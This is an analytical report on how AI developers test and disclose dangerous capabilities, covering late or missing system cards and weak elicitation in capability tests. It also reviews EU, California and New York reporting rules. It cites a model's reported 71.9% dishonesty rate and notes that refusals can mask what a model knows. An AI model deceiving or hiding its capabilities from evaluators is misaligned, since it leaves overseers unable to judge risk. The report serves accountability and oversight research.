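Meta published a single sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, stating that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that readers couldn't tell which version of the model the sentence described. Google's omission mattered more because the company let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which, according to Bowen and colleagues, made the safeguards trivial to remove. Outside testers rarely filled these gaps, because they too mostly tested models with safeguards in place.

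FAR.AI then tried measuring both things itself. It had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals. It then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the mild questions correctly, compared with about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. o1 would have seemed about as safe as Gemini to someone who saw only the compliance rates, although it had far more chemistry knowledge that an attacker could use.

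These models are old, and reporting has improved at some companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss study and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 both include results from versions trained not to refuse. The review also doesn't show why any company left results out. Google may have had no results to publish from tests run before safeguards were added.

### Late and missing reports

A developer can also omit the whole report or publish it after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major releases and had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

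Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the March release, which it had described as a preview. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version. The campaign group PauseAI's timeline, *Open Letter Background Information*, records that Google added a mention of external testers on 28 April without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

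In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that AISI and other outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google may well have done all the testing it described, but people were using the model for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read even a short account of the results.

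OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that researches questions online, weeks before publishing its system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was "not a frontier model" and that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Skipping the report is a reasonable way to save effort if the stronger models are stronger at everything dangerous. AI safety researchers also criticised Meta for including so little in its Llama 4 card. Meta was able to test extensively, since it had tried at least 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before that launch.

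xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had run dangerous-capability tests, though he gave no results. xAI has published cards for other models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and manipulation. But the company seems to have gone back to launching without one, since Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, found no card at the release of that model in July 2026. This depends on a single trade site.

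Missing reports are much more common in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. It counted results on toxicity or privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, so the 31 may include few danger tests. The companies may have tested more models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

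Companies sometimes publish test results that embarrass them. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, above the 50% limit in its own risk policy. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model was meant for programming.

### What is known about danger tests

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer running a danger test several times and publishing only the lowest score. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but nobody in that dispute seems to have claimed that OpenAI hid test runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of OpenAI's safety policy, which the company thought did not require the extra safeguards for that model.

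The closest case is OpenAI's analysis of a study of GPT-4 and biological weapons. Experts and students worked on five stages of a plan, from thinking of a threat to releasing it. According to Chan, experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a standard correction that made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages are parts of one task, and says the effect on experts is significant if the results are added together.

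The correction OpenAI used normally protects readers from a researcher who tries five tests and reports only the one that happened to work. But it does this by making real effects harder to detect, which is the wrong way to err when the purpose is to rule out danger. Suppose five independent tests each showed a benefit that chance would produce 5% of the time. None would pass the corrected threshold of 1%, yet chance would produce combined evidence that strong less than one time in a thousand. The stages of OpenAI's study may not have been independent, so its combined evidence could be weaker than this. Chan's objection is still a good one, and he could make it because OpenAI had published enough detail about the separate stages.

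The evidence of selection in danger tests therefore consists mostly of visible gaps, such as a missing card or an untested setting. Meta's private variants show that a company will test many versions when it wants a high score, but this is only indirect evidence about tests where it might prefer a low one. The variants came to light because Meta tested them on another organisation's website, where researchers could sample the comparisons. Developers run most danger tests on their own computers, so outsiders would have no comparable way to find out if a developer discarded a high score.

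## What can outsiders check from the reports developers publish?

Readers of a system card can usually find out which tests the developer ran and how the model scored. They will find it much harder to learn how thoroughly the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities, or what score would have changed its conclusion. A below-threshold finding depends on both. Several groups have compared published documents with checklists and repeatedly found these two gaps.

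### What a complete report would contain

The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaves out red teaming and trials with human users. Its writers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

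- **The threat:** which danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and an example question with a response.
- **The test:** how many questions it has, how the developer wrote and checked the grading rules, and how far graders agreed with each other.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques used.
- **The model's performance:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
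- **The comparison:** how human experts did and how the testers recruited them, or another reference point if experts are unsuitable.
- **The interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, any notable disagreement, and how long staff had to study the results before release.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a weak test, but readers could then see that the test was weak.

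In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion independently as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

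OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written answers about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. If a developer had copied the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports, it would have fully met 8 of 23 and partly met another 8. (Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so they can't all apply to one test.)

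None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Readers need the elicitation details to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test, and they need the conditions to know whether any score would have counted as dangerous.

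Smaller omissions can mislead too. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of one test.

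OpenAI's report on o3 has a similar problem. OpenAI gave the model virology questions with a single correct choice, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires selecting every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement in virology. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format after the o3 report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

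### What developers promise and what they report

Other reviews have also found elicitation details missing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what developers had reported about eight models with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The Code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers. The institute marked this requirement "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight models.

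Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined promises instead of reports. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion asks whether the company justifies that its elicitation will match the efforts of potential attackers. Five companies appear in both reviews:

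| Company | Framework's score for justifying elicitation | Model | Elicitation reported for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | GPT-5 | 12 attempts in hacking tests; tools; scaffolds, prompting and helpful-only versions "where relevant" |
| Anthropic | 75% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | five attempts on virology tasks; flexible token limits, tools and scaffolds in some tests; helpful-only versions for weapons tests |
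| Google DeepMind | 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; tools, scaffolds and prompt work |
| Meta | 50% | Llama 4 | nothing |
| xAI | 0% | Grok 4 | nothing |

The other three models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, none of which had published a framework.

Meta promised good elicitation and then reported none. Even OpenAI, whose promise scored highest, didn't specify which GPT-5 tests used a helpful-only version, a scaffold or special prompts, so readers can't tell how it elicited a particular biology result. Neither review measures how good the elicitation was, and a company may have done work that it didn't report.

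The frameworks are also too vague for an outsider to check many findings against them. No company scored above 25% for defining its capability thresholds in numbers, and many thresholds use undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Overall scores had a median of 18% and ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which has since replaced the May 2025 policy that was rated. Stelling and colleagues used a demanding standard based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 54%.

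Published reports are even weaker on the conditions testers worked under. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers evaluated (1.25).

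The reports scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 contained nothing on access and resources, such as whether the safeguards were on or how much time and computing power the testers had. Seventeen contained nothing on integrity, which covers how an organisation chose and paid its testers. Outside testers weren't reliably more open than developers. Two AISI reports on individual models averaged 1.25, but METR's three reports each averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, about the same as OpenAI's card for o1. Staufer and colleagues scored only how much the reports disclosed, so a report could get full marks for the review component by stating that there had been no review.

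### Do the results support the conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results in which their models often seem to perform well, then conclude that the models aren't too dangerous without explaining why. He also argues that the companies elicit their models' abilities poorly and share too little for outsiders to tell how poorly.

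OpenAI's o3 is his clearest example in biology. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was close to saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help in making known biological weapons, an ability that would have put them at High. It still placed o3 below High, and didn't explain why or what result would have changed that.

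Tests support a finding that a model is below a danger threshold only if a model above it would probably have scored higher. A more dangerous model than o3 might have scored higher on some of the tests, since o3's 59% on the virology questions left room for improvement. But OpenAI didn't state how much higher o3 would have had to score to be above the threshold, and beating experts evidently wasn't enough. Stein-Perlman's claim that the published results don't support the finding is therefore correct. Either OpenAI had a higher standard that it didn't disclose, or it relied on other evidence.

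OpenAI may have been right that o3 had not reached High, even though it didn't show this. Stein-Perlman thinks the results seem to suggest dangerous abilities, but written tests leave out much of what a novice would have to do in a laboratory. The eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices, though it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

The same reasoning applies to other reports from that spring. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its biological threshold and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic hadn't ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous. Anthropic had written in the card for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of its biology benchmarks was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It used the benchmark again for Claude 4 without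 repeating this warning or explaining why it no longer applied.

Hacking tests raised similar problems. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges without internet access. OpenAI judged that its models didn't solve these challenges often enough to be dangerous, but didn't say what success rate would have been. For one group of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of them.

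Stein-Perlman's best evidence of under-elicitation at Anthropic comes from part of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous model, often called Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same problems. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models.

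Anthropic wrote that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumes the main reason was worse elicitation, though he allows that there might have been a good reason for it. He may be right, but the two organisations could also have counted attempts or calculated scores differently. It's also unclear whether a better score would have changed Anthropic's finding, because a score of 1 on this benchmark roughly corresponds to an expert's solution and METR's result was only about half that. The case shows that readers couldn't use Anthropic's score to estimate the model's full ability, but it doesn't show that Anthropic missed a danger.

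A Google DeepMind case isolates the effect of allowing several attempts more clearly. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Without the company's explanation, readers might have mistaken the change for a large jump in ability.

Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples "cherry-picked" because there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that under-elicitation happens and can be large, but they can't establish his broader conclusion that, across the board, models are substantially more capable than companies report.

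The people who replied to the post don't appear to speak for any of the companies. One defended high alarm levels because benchmarks don't require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little practical help. This is probably the best defence of OpenAI's judgement on o3. But if high scores are such weak evidence of danger, a company needs other evidence for its finding and should publish it. The same commenter couldn't see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, and agreed that the lack of explanation was a problem.

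Another commenter claimed that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws in software, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. This would support the charge of under-elicitation, but the commenter gave no details. A third commenter asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test. Stein-Perlman's main complaint doesn't depend on the answer, because he asks only that each company explain its own standard.

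Stein-Perlman seems too pessimistic in expecting test results to have little effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. The month after he said this, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### What has changed since spring 2025

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some of the 2026 system cards support this. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint by naming the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 and admitting some uncertainty. Anthropic also describes its experts' rating scale and discloses a flaw in the automatic grader for DNA designs. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI explains when it tests the more expensive Pro setting separately.

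OpenAI has treated models after o3 as High in biology, so it no longer has to explain why they are below High, as it had to with o3. It still has to explain why they are below Critical.

But the arguments have become harder to follow as developers have run out of tests. Anthropic spreads its case for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2 over several cards, and the Mythos 5.1 card is unclear about which snapshot Anthropic tested, although the exact model version is one of the most basic items on the STREAM checklist. The finding also relies heavily on expert judgement, which outsiders can't repeat as they could a benchmark.

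METR discovered the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 only because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. Someone with only the system card could have objected to relying on a survey of 16 employees, but not to how Anthropic conducted it.

Reporting of computing budgets also remains poor in AI testing generally. In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues wrote that many evaluations still give a single score at one restrictive budget. They looked for the usual budget for each of five public benchmarks and found limits expressed in tokens, turns or hours. For two, they had to estimate the token equivalent from their own runs. They recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets so readers can see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

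These examples come from a few reports, most of them Anthropic's. Repeating the STREAM comparison on the 2026 cards would show the trend much more clearly.

### Which omissions have a good reason

Some details could help an attacker if published, such as a full answer to a question about making a pathogen or the transcript of a successful red-teaming session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for withheld details if an outsider had vouched for them. The public still has to trust the outsider, but doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer.

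Developers also have good reason to keep most test questions secret, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. But this doesn't justify withholding every question. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple recall or difficult planning. Publishing one would do little harm to the rest of the test, and OpenAI has published examples with the sensitive parts removed.

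A developer can reasonably keep its exact elicitation prompts and code private and let an outsider confirm that the elicitation was sound. A prompt that gets a model to plan an attack might work for an attacker too, and a good scaffold may be commercially valuable. There seems to be no comparable reason to hide the number of attempts, the token limit, the model version or the spread of scores. OpenAI has already published something more sensitive, its estimate of how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve most of a set of hacking challenges.

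The number of attempts matters most when a model fails all of them. At 95% confidence, one failure allows a true success rate of up to 95%, ten failures allow up to 26%, and 100 allow up to 3%. If a report says the model never completed the task but omits the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell which of these cases applies.

Companies can share more with outside testers than with the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of information about internal tests that a company might give such testers. Even the minimal level includes the company's account of its elicitation techniques and of any conflicting results. The next level adds confidence intervals and sample sizes, and the highest adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. The more detailed transcripts may contain hazardous information,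 which a company could redact if the result doesn't depend on it.

The reports' most damaging omission is that they don't say which results would have changed the conclusion. Developers have a partial excuse, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not know in advance how much each should count. But OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its own use, and Anthropic publishes alarm levels for many individual tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance a non-binding, indicative set of results that would point to a higher level of risk. A developer that later changed its mind could then explain why.

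Such a statement needn't reveal anything hazardous. For example, in the card for Mythos 5.2, the model that followed Mythos 5.1, no participant's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a 4 would count heavily against that finding, readers would have known that the model had come close. They could have asked why the number was so high if Anthropic had chosen an 8 instead.

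## What must developers tell regulators about their tests?

A regulator can demand details that a developer leaves out of its system card, but only where a law or an agreement gives it that right. In December 2026, developers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI regulator their test results, their methods and a small sample of raw records. California gets summaries, and no US federal law appears to require developers to report danger tests at all.

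### Europe: results, methods and some raw records

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act leaves the details open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code that developers can sign. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues say that a signatory releasing a model must, among other things, send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

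Measure 7.3 requires the developer to include in the report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain which tasks it used, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must show how the scores compare with human scores, if it has them, and how they differ between model versions and test settings. For each relevant test, it must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, plus any other transcript that materially affected its understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

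These rules would fill many of the gaps in public reports. A developer that ran a test on several checkpoints and settings could not pick just one of the scores to report. It would also have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which makes it harder to present a model's refusal to answer as a lack of knowledge. And it would have to describe its testers' access and resources, which most of the reports reviewed by Staufer and colleagues left out.

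The developer still has some control over what the AI Office sees, because it decides which results are relevant and draws the random samples itself. If the developer threw out a high-scoring run as faulty and considered it irrelevant, the rest of the report might not reveal that the run was missing.

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The second requirement comes close to covering the most damaging omission from public reports, which is the results that would have changed the conclusion. But a developer could answer in general terms without giving a score, for example by writing that a large improvement in biology would call for a new assessment. Measure 4.1, which requires "measurable" risk levels, gives the AI Office a better basis for demanding a number.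 Anthropic's definition of CB-2 has no number, and it's unclear whether expert ratings would make it measurable enough.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. The developer must detail the margin in its report, but the Code sets no minimum size.

### How hard the developer has to try

Among these rules, only the Code sets a standard for elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that are at least state of the art, and gives scaffolds, tools, computing time, prompts and fine-tuning as examples. The developer must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its own risk scenario. Its tests must also match how people are likely to use the model, including any scaffold or tools the developer plans to offer. A company that sells a stronger setting, as OpenAI does with Pro, would therefore need a good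 reason to test only the ordinary one.

The first of these requirements depends heavily on who the attackers are, which the developer decides when it writes the scenario. If the scenario describes a lone graduate with a subscription and a few hundred dollars, a modest scaffold and a few dozen attempts might be enough. A state-backed team that could steal the model would call for fine-tuning and far more computing time. A developer can make a light test look adequate by assuming a weak attacker. The model report must include the results of the developer's risk modelling, so the AI Office can object if it notices the problem.

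Under Appendix 3.4, testers need access to a helpful-only version of the model if one exists, a computing budget that allows long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that current practice may be far from the Code's standard. The shorter period isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and METR did not set out to verify a threshold finding.

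### When the report arrives

Measure 7.7 of the Code gives the AI Office access to the model report by the time the developer releases the model in the EU. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release, so people may be using the model while the AI Office is still reading the report.

If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may also send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must contain the justification for releasing the model and any important changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the test results, methods and samples that Measure 7.3 requires. For about three weeks, the regulator could therefore have the developer's conclusion and argument without most of the evidence.

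After release, the developer must update the report if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more computing time for the model or better test methods. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. Anthropic reversed its finding for Mythos 5.2 a day after release, which seems like it would require an update.

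Signatories have to give the public only a summary of the model report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticises this limit because it reduces public scrutiny (CSET, 2025). Independent researchers can't check whether the conclusions in confidential reports follow from the results, as Reed and colleagues did for public reports, so they have to rely on the AI Office to notice when they don't.

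### The exemption from outside testing

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. A developer can skip the independent evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, and it can rely mainly on its own lightweight benchmarks to show this.

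To use this second exemption, the developer chooses a safe reference model. It can choose one that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has completed the full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

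- it creates no materially different risk scenario
- it scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error
- it has no known differences that could foreseeably make it materially more dangerous

The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

Weak elicitation can therefore remove the outside test most likely to expose it. Suppose the older model scored 60% on a hacking benchmark. The new model also scores 60% under the same token limit, but would score 75% with a higher limit. The two models look equally dangerous, so the developer doesn't appoint outside evaluators. The developer would probably have broken the Code's elicitation rule, which also covers these benchmarks, but the AI Office would have to work that out from the developer's own account.

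Small gains could also add up. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the one before, the fifth scores ten points above the original reference model. The Code doesn't seem to prohibit such a chain, as long as each model completes the rest of the assessment and the developer allows a wide enough margin for uncertainty. The original reference model may also be a weak starting point. OpenAI's o3 is old enough to serve as one, but OpenAI never explained why o3's results placed it below High in biology.

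There is still a good reason for the exemption. Few people are qualified to run these tests, and examining every small model that is plainly weaker than its predecessor would waste their time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would be a harder case, because it slightly beat the supposedly stronger Mythos 5 on some automated tests.

A developer that uses the exemption must justify it in the model report, so the AI Office can see the argument. Hardly anyone else could check it, because a "similarly safe or safer" finding also removes the developer's duties to publish a summary of the report and to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release.

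### Signatories, non-signatories and Article 91

The Code is voluntary. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, the list included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing has practical advantages. As CSET explains, regulators will presume that a developer that follows the Code is complying with the Act, which gives it more legal certainty and less paperwork. (The Code's own objectives add that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.)

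A developer that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice has the same obligations under the AI Act, but must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them. It must keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation methods and results, and supply this on request. It hasn't committed to sending a model report when it releases a model, or to attaching five samples from each test, so the Commission may have to ask for each of these.

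It can do so under Article 91 of the Act, which covers signatories and non-signatories alike. The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. It must state the purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. A request could cover discarded runs or full evaluation logs if the Commission can show why it needs them. (Article 92, a separate power, allows it to evaluate the model itself.)

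The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and it reportedly sent its first information requests that month. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine that large should discourage developers from hiding an alarming test run if they think the Commission might ask about it.

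The Commission needs enough skilled staff to ask the right questions. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed the strictest rules would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. If ten developers each released four models a year and ran 15 tests on each model, the AI Office would receive results from 600 tests and at least 3,000 samples a year.

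### California: summaries for the public and the state

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

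A developer can use a system card as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires, so the state routinely receives no more information about tests on a released model than the public does. The law does not specify how the developer must run its tests or elicit the model's capabilities, and it does not require the developer to disclose the number of attempts, the token limit or any transcripts. A developer can meet the reporting duty by writing "below threshold" with a short summary of its results.

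In addition to the summaries they publish, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public doesn't see this summary, which is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Internal use matters for automated AI research because a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The law doesn't require developers to send the office the underlying test results.

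Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe, where possible, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention requirement doesn't cover test logs that developers never included in those documents.

A misleading finding is risky under SB 53, which prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that deliberately weakened a test would not meet the good-faith condition. Even a developer that honestly relied on a rushed test might have made an unreasonable statement. The state would probably need internal records to prove intent, and the Attorney General could seek them in a lawsuit.

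Employees could also provide that evidence. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a substantial danger. An employee who saw a company discard a high score could report it without relying on the published summary. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

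Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a promise to test with strong elicitation becomes enforceable. But Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks vague, which makes them hard to violate. Because a stricter framework gives the state more to enforce, SB 53 may encourage developers to be cautious about what they promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

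Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a fair description of how California would find out about a weak test, because although the law makes lying riskier, it doesn't give the state the records that would reveal a lie.

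### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to preserving useful test records. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep information on their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. They would have had to keep it for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. They would not have had to send it to the state, but an investigator could have looked for it later.

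The governor and the legislature dropped the clause on replicable test records during negotiations. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that the governor signed the original bill in December, after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend it in the new year. The amendment in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. Its transparency and reporting sections require summaries of risk assessments and their results, but do not mention replicable test records.

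Losing this clause matters because a developer's choices about its tests are recorded in few other places. If an attack later gave reason to think that a model had been above the threshold, investigators would want to know how many attempts the developer had made, and with which scaffold. Under the new text, a developer must keep for five years whatever it redacted from its published documents, but the redacted material may include none of these details.

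The amended act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act is slightly stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, and report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. They must also agree on any alternative schedule for their internal-use summaries with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final act also omits the outside audits that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

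Illinois has adopted a similar framework in SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028. How much the audits will reveal about a below-threshold finding depends on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that the developer ran the tests in its framework, they could approve a test that gave the model one attempt and a low token limit, which they could object to if they read the logs.

### The federal duty that disappeared

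For a little over a year, the US government required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could find and exploit software flaws. Companies also had to describe what they had done to improve the model's safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed these requirements using the Defense Production Act.

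President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for test results, but it did not say whether companies had to include transcripts or failed runs. The Commerce Department proposed more detailed rules with quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rules, so nobody found out how much evidence the government would have received.

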